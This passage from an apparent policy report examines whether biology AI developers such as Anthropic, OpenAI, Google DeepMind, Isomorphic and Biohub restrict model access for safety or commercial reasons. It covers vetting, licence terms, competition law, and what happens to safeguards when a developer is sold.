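The August retraining of the classifier, which cut fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, is just as ambiguous. It meant that Anthropic annoyed far fewer customers who wanted help with a blood test or a biology course, which is good for business. It is also good policy, because these requests bring some benefit and carry almost no chance of misuse. They pass both society's test and the developer's, so approving them doesn't show which test Anthropic was using. In the invented example,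 the two tests give different results only for applicants with a p between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 200.

Professional biology comes closest to that zone. Drug companies have plenty of money, yet Anthropic kept the subjects they work on blocked and admitted that Fable wasn't yet usable for drug development. This is some evidence that safety counted for a good deal, but it is weakened by the fact that Anthropic postponed the revenue more than it gave it up. The company was already planning to serve those customers through trusted access, and it opened its verification programme the following month.

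Anthropic's August announcement deserves some suspicion for quantifying the fall in fallbacks, which customers would welcome, but not how many dangerous requests the new classifier might let through. It said only that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. There is a good reason to withhold such a figure, since it could encourage people looking for gaps. Without it, though, outsiders can see how customers benefited but not how much, if at all, the change reduced safety. Anthropic also redefined its threshold for help with novel weapons that year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and that change could likewise be read as a reasonable precaution or as favoring customers over safety.

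### The order in which GPT-Rosalind opened

OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to one group after another during 2026, and the order gives another chance to see whether money or caution came first.

| Month | Who could apply | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| April | Qualified enterprise customers in the United States | Research preview |
| May | Biodefence developers, and selected US government and allied partners | OpenAI sponsors the developers' access |
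| June | Eligible organisations worldwide | Trusted access; an Enterprise account no longer needed |
| October | Academic laboratories at US universities | Free seats for a limited time |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) named the drug companies Amgen and Moderna among the first customers. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* added the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk in June, on the 3rd according to Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026). OpenAI ended the research preview in September, and its published prices took effect on 5 October. Ten days later, OpenAI published *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. A Russian-language article, *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026), describes the academic offer as free access for up to 30 seats and up to 12 months, after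 selection and vetting.

Large companies got access first and academics last, six months later, which could suggest commercial motives. The academic offer arrived just after paid pricing began, and it runs out after a year, when some laboratories may decide to pay. The application process also combines sales with safety review. The model's help page, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, invites institutional applicants to contact the sales team. After the reviews, a representative of the institution must acknowledge the pricing before anyone can start work.

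A security specialist might have admitted organisations in much the same order. Large drug companies have security staff, legal departments and procedures for dangerous materials. OpenAI could watch a small group of them in one country and learn from that before admitting organisations that are harder to check. University laboratories often have weaker security and a steady turnover of students, which is a decent reason to admit them later. OpenAI published prices only in October, so the early approvals may not have brought in much money directly, although being able to name Amgen and Moderna as customers surely had some value.

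Revenue explains the May opening least well. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offered free API use to academic, non-profit and government-affiliated teams and to small and medium-sized companies. Those with a suitable biodefence project could therefore apply for free access five months before the academic plan existed. Early partners included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. In the calculation, these applicants have a very large b and a small r, and a developer following society's test would want to admit them early.

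The free biodefence programme should count as some evidence against the commercial explanation. Government goodwill is valuable to a company that sells to governments and is regulated by them. But if commercial benefit can include goodwill, future sales, publicity or anything else a company might want, no approval could ever count against that explanation.

The geographic limit on the academic plan, however, suggests that access partly depends on who can pay. Since June a drug company in Denmark has been able to apply for GPT-Rosalind, but a Danish university laboratory can't use the free academic plan, which is limited to the United States. The laboratory would need an Enterprise or Business agreement, or a biodefence project. A Danish scientist seems no more dangerous on a free seat than on a paid one, so the likeliest reason for the limit is that OpenAI wants to restrict how much it gives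 away, which is legitimate. OpenAI also leaves API access out of the academic plan, which probably both saves computing costs and helps it monitor users more closely.

By November OpenAI had also divided GPT-Rosalind into two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and comes with stricter monitoring. Research is for frontier biology, and an organisation approved for Discovery needs a further review to get it. OpenAI offers its newest version, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, only to a limited set of organisations approved for Research. A company that cared only about revenue would be unlikely to put a second review between a paying customer and a more capable product, so risk does seem to affect how OpenAI sorts its customers, even if money affects which organisations become customers.

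### When the developer has too much to lose

The invented example depends on s being tiny, and there are good reasons to think it isn't for a large, famous developer. A company whose model helped someone cause an outbreak could face lawsuits, lose customers and attract harsh regulation. These consequences would be especially damaging if the company was about to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic filed for such a listing in October 2026. The market was expected to value the company at more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If a disaster that did $10 billion of harm reduced that value by 1%, the owners would lose $10 billion, and s would be 1 instead of 0.001. The developer's limit on p would then be about 1 in 200,000, four times as strict as society's. The developer would turn away an applicant with a 1 in 100,000 chance of misuse,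 even though that applicant's work would leave society about $100,000 better off on average.

On these numbers, making developers fully liable for disasters would lead them to refuse too many people, because they would bear all of the harm while collecting only a quarter of the benefit. Nobody's accounts record the loss to patients who never get a drug because a laboratory couldn't use the model.

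Anthropic's filing gives this argument some support. The company told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also warned that it could be sued over harm caused by its models. Safety had already become a problem for the listing in September. A researcher resigned and accused the company of acting irresponsibly, and Anthropic publicly defended its safeguards, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

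However, a list of risk factors doesn't measure s. Companies going public routinely list everything that might go wrong, partly so that shareholders can't complain later. The filing shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought a safety failure could hurt the company, but not that the person reviewing an application feels that pressure, or feels it more than pressure to bring in customers.

A developer might also escape much of the loss, because investigators would have to trace the disaster to its model, which could be difficult if the culprit had used several tools. Suppose that if the disaster were traced to its model, the developer would lose $2.5 billion, the amount that makes its limit match society's, but the chance of that is only one in ten. Its expected share of the harm drops to 0.025, and its limit on p loosens to about 1 in 5,000. Hosting the model makes tracing easier because the developer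 keeps logs, but it also leaves much of the evidence with the company that has the most to lose.

Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the reputation of the whole industry. This shared risk gives every developer a reason to be strict about whom it approves. But that reason is weaker because competitors bear part of the harm from a company's carelessness, and because a careful company can still suffer for a disaster it did nothing to cause.

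A developer might also be unable to pay for the harm. Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Without insurance, the company would bear more of the loss itself, which would raise s, but only until it ran out of money, after which the victims would bear the rest.

This limit matters most for small developers. A start-up worth $100 million can't lose more than $100 million, so in a $10 billion disaster its s is at most 0.01. With the other numbers unchanged, it would approve anyone whose chance of misuse is below about 1 in 2,000, a threshold 25 times too lax. Such a company may also need each customer more. Many of the firms that build specialised biology models are closer to this start-up than to Anthropic.

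A severe pandemic could do far more harm than even a trillion-dollar company has to lose. If the harm were $20 trillion, society would want p below about 1 in 100 million before approving our applicant. A developer with $1 trillion to lose would approve the applicant if p were below about 1 in 20 million. The developer, which was four times too strict about the smaller disaster, would therefore be five times too lax about the larger one, which biosecurity specialists worry about most.

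Going public could also increase the pressure to grow. Shareholders who would punish a disaster also expect growth every quarter, and growth is much easier to observe than a slightly lower chance of an outbreak. In Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report from September 2026, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, described the field as one of the company's biggest areas of investment. Kauderer-Abrams also spoke of "always balancing" better models for medicine against the need to limit risk. Nobody outside the company can see how it strikes that balance for a given applicant.

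## When an applicant competes with the developer

Some applicants want a model so they can make products that compete with the developer's own. The approval calculation in the previous section set the cost of helping such a rival at zero. Suppose the developer has a drug programme worth $1 billion if it reaches the market first, and a small biotechnology company offers $50,000 to use the model on the same disease. If access raises the company's chance of getting there first by 1 in 1,000, approval costs the developer $1 million on average, so it will refuse even if misuse is impossible. With these invented numbers, refusing is more profitable whenever access raises the company's chance by more than about 1 in 20,000.

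A developer has less to lose by giving a competitor access if the competitor can download an equally good model for free. Refusal would then barely affect the competition between them, so the developer has little reason to turn down the fee.

### How AlphaFold 3 came out

Google DeepMind built AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs, its sister company in drug design. Kahn (2024) reported in *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes* that Demis Hassabis was chief executive of both companies. Isomorphic was already using the model to look for drugs and had Eli Lilly and Novartis as partners.

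When AlphaFold 3 appeared in *Nature* on 8 May 2024, outsiders could use it only through a website, AlphaFold Server. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) lists the limits: non-commercial use only, ten predictions a day, and no predictions of proteins together with potential drugs. Users had to choose small molecules from a fixed list of common biological molecules.

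That list left out the most commercially valuable part of the advance, which was predicting how proteins interact with small molecules. In the two companies' own tests, AlphaFold 3 accurately predicted 76% of these interactions, compared with 52% for the best earlier software. Most drugs are small molecules, so drug designers would want this ability.

Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, explained to Nature that the company had to balance scientific access against "not compromising Isomorphic’s ability to pursue commercial drug discovery".

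Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected at once in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, an open letter to Nature's editors. They complained that nobody could test the AlphaFold 3 paper's central claims about drug-like molecules. The paper came with pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms, which they expected would take months to turn into working software. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for Nature and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* reports that the letter had more than 1,000 signatures by the end of May.

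Server-only access to AlphaFold 3 limited some scientists more than others. Dunbrack told GEN that a cell biologist interested in one pair of proteins could manage with the server, while someone developing new methods needed to run predictions in bulk. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University pointed out that outsiders had learned a lot about AlphaFold 2 by studying where it failed, and couldn't do the same for AlphaFold 3 without its weights.

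Within days, DeepMind and Isomorphic promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and DeepMind doubled the daily limit to 20. On 11 November 2024, DeepMind released the code and began offering the weights to academics on request. The protest was probably a large part of the reason, but drug companies, which the launch had also excluded, still can't use the weights. Unlike academics, they couldn't embarrass a company that wanted scientific recognition for its paper.

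The restrictions have since loosened a little. *AlphaFold Server*, a training page from the European Bioinformatics Institute, lists a daily limit of 30 jobs. By June 2026 Google DeepMind had also moved the code to the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. A company can therefore run the code, but only with weights it has trained itself or obtained from someone else.

### Who brought up biosecurity

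The suggestion that biosecurity might explain the missing code came from Nature. DeepMind didn't switch from a commercial justification for the limits to a safety one. Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024) that the journal weighs many factors in such decisions, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". She was describing the journal's general approach and didn't say that biosecurity had decided this case.

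DeepMind's own assessment, *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024), concluded on launch day that the model could "be safely released" and did not materially raise risk compared with other available structure predictors. The company had consulted more than 50 experts. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from ASBMB, a society of American biochemists, noted that DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as a reason for limiting access.

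Griffin and colleagues were writing about release through a server, and might have been more cautious about releasing the weights. But they based their conclusion on what the model adds to existing tools, and that doesn't depend on who hosts it. Six months later the company was sending the weights to academics.

The server had one restriction that was clearly about safety. It blocked a small number of viral protein sequences to test screening methods that more dangerous models might need later. DeepMind kept the block narrow to avoid hindering useful research.

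AlphaFold 3 is therefore strong evidence that rivalry can shape access to a biology model. It is only weak evidence that developers disguise rivalry as safety, because Kohli gave the commercial reason openly. A company with a more dangerous model would find it much easier to omit that reason and cite only safety.

### The successor that nobody outside can apply for

In February 2026 Isomorphic announced a more powerful system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE). Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported that IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest part of a protein–drug structure test, where the molecules are unlike those in the training data. It also produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions as AlphaFold 3 on a set of antibodies and their targets.

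Isomorphic has released neither the model nor its methods. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi called it a major advance on the scale of an "AlphaFold4", but added that "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic uses the system in its own drug programmes and makes versions of it for work with partners, who now include Johnson & Johnson. In May 2026 it raised $2.1 billion to scale the system up, according to AAP's *Isomorphic Labs secures $2.1 Billion funding*.

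Isomorphic keeps IsoDDE as an ordinary trade secret and takes no applications for access, so it doesn't reject anyone on safety grounds. This arrangement is more honest than a vetting process with a hidden commercial purpose, but it gives other scientists far less than AlphaFold Server does.

How much rivals lose is uncertain. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe cautioned in 2024 that a company can't tell from a better predicted structure whether a drug will be toxic or will break down in the bloodstream or liver. If Lowe is right, the 1 in 1,000 in the invented example may be too high for many applicants.

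### What the terms forbid

Kohli's explanation covered one launch, but the same interests appear in the contracts users accept. The table compares Google DeepMind's terms for AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome with EvolutionaryScale's commercial licence for ESM3 and related models. That licence predates the company's sale to Biohub.

| Terms | Commercial use | Training other models |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 weights | No, including research on behalf of companies | No structure predictors "similar to AlphaFold 3" |
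| AlphaFold Server | No; users also can't put the outputs into docking or screening tools | No similar structure predictors |
| AlphaGenome API, June 2025 | No | No similar predictors of variant effects |
| AlphaGenome weights, December 2025 | No | None, except as the terms expressly permit |
| EvolutionaryScale licence, 2025 | Yes, for a fee, including drug discovery | No models that "compete with EvolutionaryScale", no distilled copies, no other general biology models |

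The extra rule for AlphaFold Server keeps its predictions out of a standard step in drug discovery, in which docking and screening software tests how well large numbers of candidate drugs fit a protein. A distilled copy is a new model trained to imitate the outputs of an existing model.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) seem looser than the API terms in one respect. They let a university modify the model and share the resulting versions, including distilled copies, with other non-commercial organisations. But the university can't share the model or its predictions with a company, even an industrial partner, except indirectly through a scientific publication, an open-source release or journalism.

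The two developers' access rules differ in ways that match their businesses. Google's sister company designs drugs, and Google's terms exclude drug companies. EvolutionaryScale sold access to its models, so it allowed drug companies to use them but excluded people building rival models. It counted a university as commercial if the university patented the outputs for drug development. If these rules were mainly about biological danger, the two developers would probably have excluded more similar groups.

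### Sorting the restrictions

A restriction is more likely to serve safety than commercial interests if it would still make sense for a developer with no product to protect, and if it depends on how dangerous a request is rather than on what kind of customer is asking.

| Restriction | Sensible with no product to protect? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold Server's block on some viral sequences | Yes | Hazard |
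| AlphaGenome's ban on dangerous or malicious activities | Yes | Hazard |
| AlphaGenome's ban on clinical use | Yes, since nobody has validated it for patients | Hazard to patients |
| AlphaFold Server's daily limit | Yes, since computing costs money | Neither |
| AlphaFold Server's fixed list of small molecules | Hardly | Type of research |
| Bans on commercial use | No | Customer type |
| Bans on training similar models | Sometimes | Type of competitor |

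Someone could defend the fixed list of molecules on safety grounds. Predictions of how small molecules bind to proteins might help someone search for poisons, much as researchers once used a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules. But academics who get the weights can enter any molecule, and a university chemist isn't obviously safer than one at Pfizer.

The bans on training similar models are harder to classify. A rival could use a hosted model's outputs to train a copy with the same abilities and none of the safeguards, so the developer of a dangerous model would want such a ban even if it sold nothing. This defence doesn't fit AlphaFold 3 well, because DeepMind judged that the model added no material risk. It doesn't fit the wording of the bans either, because they cover models that do the same job, whereas a rule about danger would cover any model with hazardous abilities, even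 one quite unlike the original.

Even the daily limit may have served both purposes. Limiting users to ten predictions a day saved computing costs, but also made it impractical for them to screen thousands of proteins, which Isomorphic could do freely. The two questions can be used to classify rules by their effects, but not to determine why they were written.

### The right to protect an investment

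A restriction with no safety purpose may still be fair. Google and Isomorphic paid for the researchers and the computing, and a company that had to give its best model to every competitor might not build the next one. Isomorphic's investors presumably put in $2.1 billion because they expect it to keep an advantage. Google could also have kept AlphaFold 3 to itself, and academics would then have had no free server.

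The protesters largely accepted this. Wankowicz and colleagues wrote that companies "have the right to capitalize on their innovations". They objected to companies getting a scientific journal's approval for claims that other scientists couldn't check.

AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of about 200,000 structures that scientists worked out by experiment, often with public money. It allows commercial use without conditions, so Google has no legal obligation to the archive's contributors. The argument for giving something back is moral, and free academic access partly satisfies it.

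A developer is entitled to refuse a competitor access to protect its investment, as long as it gives that as the reason. If it calls the refusal a safety decision, it is asking the applicant and the public to defer to a judgment about danger that nobody made.

### Ability and incentive

Competition lawyers call it foreclosure when a supplier refuses to supply firms that compete with its own downstream business, or supplies them on worse terms. To judge whether foreclosure is likely, regulators ask whether the supplier could harm those firms and whether it would profit from doing so.

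The main precedent in the life sciences is Illumina's purchase of Grail. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, had founded Grail and later spun it off. Grail developed a blood test that looks for many cancers at once. When Illumina bought it back in 2021 for more than $7 billion, several other companies were working on similar tests that ran on Illumina's machines.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that Illumina could shut out or hinder rival makers of cancer tests because they had no adequate alternative supplier. Without refusing anyone outright, it could have raised prices, delivered late, or been slow to provide technical help and new features. It also had an incentive to do so, because it stood to earn much more from a successful cancer test than from selling sequencing supplies to a rival.

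Illumina had offered customers a 12-year contract guaranteeing equal treatment, with a firewall to keep their confidential information away from Grail. In 2023 the FTC ruled this inadequate and ordered Illumina to sell Grail. Later that year a federal appeals court found substantial evidence that the merger would harm competition, but sent the case back because the FTC had set too high a standard for the contract. Illumina then gave up and spun Grail off in 2024. The European Commission also prohibited the merger, though the EU's highest court later ruled that the Commission lacked the power to review it.

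In May 2024, Google and Isomorphic had both the ability and the incentive to hold back competitors by denying them access to AlphaFold 3. No public model matched it, and Isomorphic was competing with the companies it excluded. That ability has since weakened as open alternatives have appeared. It may be strong again with IsoDDE, if the system is as far ahead as Isomorphic reports.

Developers of hosted models could also use the less visible methods from the Illumina case. They could approve a competitor but give it a lower daily limit, an older version or a slow review of each renewal, and a list of approved applicants wouldn't show any of this.

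### What competition law requires

The Illumina case arose under merger law, which lets regulators act before any harm occurs. Merger law applies when companies combine, but Alphabet founded Isomorphic itself. An excluded drug company would therefore have to rely on the law against abuse of market power, which is much less favourable to it.

In the United States, a firm can generally choose its customers, even if it is a monopolist. The Supreme Court explained in Verizon v. Trinko (2004) that forcing firms to share what gives them an advantage could discourage investment. The main exception comes from Aspen Skiing (1985). The owner of three of the four ski mountains in Aspen stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell lift tickets to that competitor even at the full retail price. The owner's willingness to give up a profitable arrangement suggested that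 its purpose was to damage a rival.

A developer that has never given competitors access is therefore much safer legally than one that gave them access and then withdrew it. This gives a cautious company some reason to keep a model private from the start, as with IsoDDE.

If an excluded firm showed that a monopolist had harmed competition, US courts would consider the monopolist's justification and whether it was a pretext. Courts haven't always accepted safety arguments. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's claim that competitive bidding among engineers would endanger the public. That case concerned an agreement among competitors, so it is more relevant to developers who jointly decide whom to exclude than to one acting alone.

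EU law places more duties on dominant firms. Under the traditional test, from the 1998 Bronner case, a refusal to give a rival access is abusive if the access is indispensable to the rival, the refusal would probably eliminate all competition from that rival, and there is no objective justification. A refusal to license intellectual property is usually abusive only if it also blocks a new product that customers want.

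The Android Auto judgment of February 2025 made things easier for some applicants. SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking’s refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025) gives the background. In 2018 the energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations. It asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's screen. Reuters' *Google loses fight on Android Auto access* (2025) reports that Google declined, citing security and the lack of a suitable template. Italy's competition authority fined Google €102 million.

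The EU court sided with the authority on the main points. Clifford Chance's *EU Court Rules* (2025) explains that the strict indispensability test does not apply to a platform built for sharing with third parties. A refusal can be abusive even if the excluded company later succeeds without access, according to Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025).

Security can justify a refusal, but only if the concern is real. Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), a dominant firm may refuse where no template exists and granting access "would compromise the security or integrity of the platform". Otherwise, the firm may have to build the template and can ask for fair payment. Taylor Wessing (2025) adds that failing to respond to a request may itself suggest that the refusal isn't justified.

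Under this reasoning, the developer of a biology model would have to show that admitting a particular applicant was dangerous and that ordinary vetting wouldn't solve the problem. A ban on all companies would be hard to justify, because the danger of a request doesn't depend on whether the user makes a profit. It would also be hard to justify refusing an applicant without giving reasons, as Google's "sole discretion" over AlphaFold 3's weights allows it to do.

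But few applicants would get that far. They would first have to prove that the developer was dominant, which is difficult when close substitutes are free. Google could argue that it built AlphaFold Server for academics and never meant to share it with drug companies. It could also argue that connecting an app to a car screen is very different from handing over a trained model, and ask the court to apply the stricter rules for intellectual property. Court cases are also slow. Enel's dispute began in 2018 and reached judgment in Luxembourg in 2025, and most biology models would be obsolete after that long.

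### Anthropic's interest in drugs

Anthropic sells AI to drug companies and has begun doing its own biology. Reuters reported in September 2026, in a story carried by NDTV, that the company had built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. It had also bought the start-up Coefficient Bio, for a reported $400 million in stock, to help it build tools for drug development. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, sits on Anthropic's board.

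Anthropic's statements leave it somewhat unclear whether it competes with drug companies. In June Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, said it would do preclinical work in areas that drug companies find financially unattractive. In September a spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that "we're not competing with pharma and biotech companies", and that Anthropic had decided not to run clinical trials for now, partly because of concerns about competition.

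Anthropic has some ability to shut out competitors, since a drug company that wants Anthropic's best help with biology has to pass the vetting for Mythos. But a rejected company could go to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which makes Anthropic's position much weaker than Illumina's.

Anthropic's incentive to refuse a competing drug company looks weak. It has no drug on the market or in trials, and its customers include Genentech, Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo Nordisk. Refusing one of them to protect an early research project would cost Anthropic revenue and alarm the others. Anthropic is probably more tempted to approve large drug companies too readily than to refuse them.

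Smaller applicants have more reason to worry. If Anthropic works on rare and neglected diseases, its work is most likely to overlap with that of small biotechnology companies, universities and charities. These applicants bring in little money, so Anthropic would lose little by refusing them or keeping them waiting. There is no evidence that it has done so.

A company applying for Mythos has to explain its work to Anthropic, which then monitors how the company uses the model. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that customers may fear Anthropic will learn from their drug programmes, although it walls off their data. Illumina's customers had a similar concern, which is why its contract included a firewall. Monitoring the use of an AI model serves a safety purpose, so the developer can't simply stop doing it.

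Narasimhan's seat raises a different issue, because Novartis competes with many companies that might apply. Directors don't normally review applications, and Anthropic may well have rules that keep Narasimhan out of them. But a reviewer could know that a director's company would benefit from a refusal, and that is enough for a conflict of interest under the National Academies' definition. US law also restricts people from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions when little of their business overlaps. Anthropic therefore has a legal as well as a commercial reason to stay out of the drug business, or at least to deny being in it.

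Anthropic's assurance that it isn't competing is believable for now, since it matches how the company makes money. Its limit on clinical trials might not hold, because a promising molecule with no partner would give Anthropic a good humanitarian reason to run a trial itself. Anthropic would then have a product to protect.

### Whether exclusion defeats itself

Drug companies that couldn't use AlphaFold 3 soon had a similar model. Ouyang reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built Boltz-1 because they wanted an open equivalent that companies could use too. They released it in November 2024, the same month academics got AlphaFold 3's weights. Boltz-2 followed in June 2025 and could predict how strongly a potential drug binds to a protein, which AlphaFold 3 can't. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Boltz-2 Released to Democratize AI Molecular Modeling for Drug Discovery*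 notes that Boltz-2's licence lets drug developers use the model internally with their own data.

Some of the excluded companies backed another replacement, OpenFold3. The non-profit OpenFold began work on it after AlphaFold 3 came out, according to scalingbiotech's *Open source protein models*. Bristol Myers Squibb, Novo Nordisk, Bayer, Roche and UCB belong to OpenFold's consortium. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has released a third alternative, Protenix.

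The software page *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* lists seven models, all under licences that allow commercial use. It also reports a quick check on one small designed protein, showing how far, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), each predicted structure was from the real one.

| Model | Average error (ångströms) |
|---|---|
| Boltz-2 | 0.52 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 0.61 |
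| Protenix-v2 | 0.67 |
| RoseTTAFold3 | 0.99 |
| OpenDDE | 1.59 |
| IntelliFold-v2 | 1.63 |
| OpenFold3 | 1.74 |
| Chai-1 | 1.75 |

Testing these models on one small protein with no drug attached isn't enough to rank them for drug discovery. In February 2026, Scientific American judged more broadly that models patterned on AlphaFold 3 had come close to fully matching it.

Scientists would probably have rebuilt AlphaFold 3 even without Google's restrictions. OpenFold began in 2022 as an effort to reproduce AlphaFold 2, whose weights were already public but whose training code wasn't. But shutting out drug companies gave those companies a reason to help pay for rebuilding AlphaFold 3, and gave the builders a large group of users who had no access to the original.

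Exclusion partly worked for Isomorphic. It had the best model largely to itself for at least six months and used the time to work on a successor, IsoDDE, which should be harder to copy. The people who rebuilt AlphaFold 3 had a detailed paper and pseudocode, whereas Isomorphic's 27-page report on IsoDDE explains little about how it works. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, nevertheless told Nature that IsoDDE was a baseline "to match — but also to pass", and that existing data left plenty of room for improvement.

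Open copies of AlphaFold 3 have probably done far more good than harm, since the original added little risk, but open copies of a model at the top of Carter and Butchello's scale could be dangerous. If the developer of such a model shut out drug companies for commercial reasons, they might build a private equivalent, but they might instead pay for an open one that anyone could download without being vetted. A developer that wants its safety controls to last has good reason to admit competitors who pass the vetting, because they are the most able to build a replacement without those controls.

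## What happens to access when a developer fails, is sold or changes course

If the developer of a hosted model closes, is sold or changes its plans, researchers can lose the model in the middle of a project, and the public can lose the safeguards around it, such as vetting, screening and logs. The same event can prevent one of these losses while causing the other.

| Event | Researchers' access | Safeguards |
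|---|---|---|
| The developer closes and deletes the weights | Lost | No longer needed |
| A drug company buys the model for its own use | Lost to everyone else | Up to the buyer |
| A new owner publishes the weights | Secure | Mostly lost for downloaded copies |
| A new host takes over under the old rules | Kept | Kept |
| A government suspends the service | Lost while the order lasts | Kept |

EvolutionaryScale's sale led to a mixture of the third and fourth outcomes.

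### From Meta to Biohub

The scientists behind ESM3 built an early language model for proteins at Meta in 2019. Meta disbanded the team in 2023. The founders of EvolutionaryScale left that April and started the company in July, according to its launch announcement (EvolutionaryScale, 2024). Meta had already published the weights of their previous model, ESM2, so other scientists could keep using it.

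EvolutionaryScale raised more than $142 million in seed funding from investors including Amazon, Lux Capital and Nvidia's venture arm. In June 2024 it launched ESM3, with a small version for non-commercial download and larger ones behind an API. The launch post, *ESM3*, now on the website of the company's new owner, Biohub, promised to evaluate the risks of models before deployment, adopt guardrails and keep governments informed. EvolutionaryScale was also a public benefit corporation, whose directors had to weigh a social purpose alongside profit, but neither this legal form nor the promises prevented its sale.

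EvolutionaryScale was sold in November 2025. Its law firm, Gunderson Dettmer, announced the sale in *Gunderson Client EvolutionaryScale Team Joins Biohub in Strategic Transaction with Chan Zuckerberg* (2025), without giving a price. The team joined Biohub, a non-profit founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, and EvolutionaryScale co-founder Alex Rives became Biohub's head of science. The scientists had left another Zuckerberg organisation two and a half years earlier.

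Biohub kept the service running. According to its software guide, *A world model of protein biology*, the API moved to Biohub's own web address, and some of the code still refers to Forge, EvolutionaryScale's old platform. For most users, the move probably meant getting a new access key and changing a few lines of code.

### Which models opened

On 27 May 2026, Biohub released ESMC, a family of models that turn protein sequences into representations other software can use, and ESMFold2, a structure predictor built on the largest of them. Biohub (2026) reported using ESMFold2 to design proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology. Between 36% and 88% of the smaller designs worked in laboratory tests, depending on the target.

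The table compares access before and after the sale. The sizes are numbers of parameters, the individual values that make up a model's weights.

| Model | EvolutionaryScale, early 2025 | Biohub, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ESM3-open, 1.4 billion | Download, non-commercial | Download, MIT licence |
| ESM3 small, medium (7 billion) and large (98 billion) | API only | API only |
| ESMC, 300 million | Download, open licence | Download, MIT licence |
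| ESMC, 600 million | Download, non-commercial | Download, MIT licence |
| ESMC, 6 billion | API only | Download, MIT licence |
| ESMFold2 | Not yet released | Download, mainly MIT licence |

The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell copies, so drug companies gained as much as universities.

In November 2026, EvolutionaryScale's website still offered the main ESM3 models (small, medium and large) only through the API, while the separate ESM3-open could be downloaded. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) adds that the API for the two larger versions includes safety filtering. Biohub may be withholding the models out of caution, or because it sees little point in releasing a large model from 2024. Either way, if Biohub switched them off, nobody outside the organization could run them.

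### What happened to the safeguards

One safeguard remained after the sale. EvolutionaryScale had trained ESM3-open without data on viruses or some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents, and Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* describes the same filtering. Because the data was filtered before training, no later owner has to maintain the safeguard. As with Evo 2, users can still weaken it with further training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that this took few resources for similar protein models.

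The newer models may not have this protection. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* lists three sources of protein sequences for ESMC and doesn't mention removing viral ones. Biohub may still have removed some, but it isn't safe to assume that ESM3-open's filter carried over.

Biohub assessed the risks before publishing its models. Its safety team compared the models with existing open ones and tested whether they helped with particular tasks relevant to misuse. Few developers do this much, and Epoch AI found documented risk assessments for only 2.5% of 1,196 biological models. But Biohub was judging its own work, and an organisation committed to open science has a reason to conclude that a release is safe, even if it sells nothing.

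Biohub's platform blocks keywords and sequences linked to controlled pathogens and toxins. Researchers who need them can apply for an exception through Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, and approval can take up to 30 days. But anyone with suitable hardware can download ESMC 6B and run it without the block. Other companies can host it too. Phylo (2026) offered both ESMC 6B and ESMFold2 on its platform on the day of the release.

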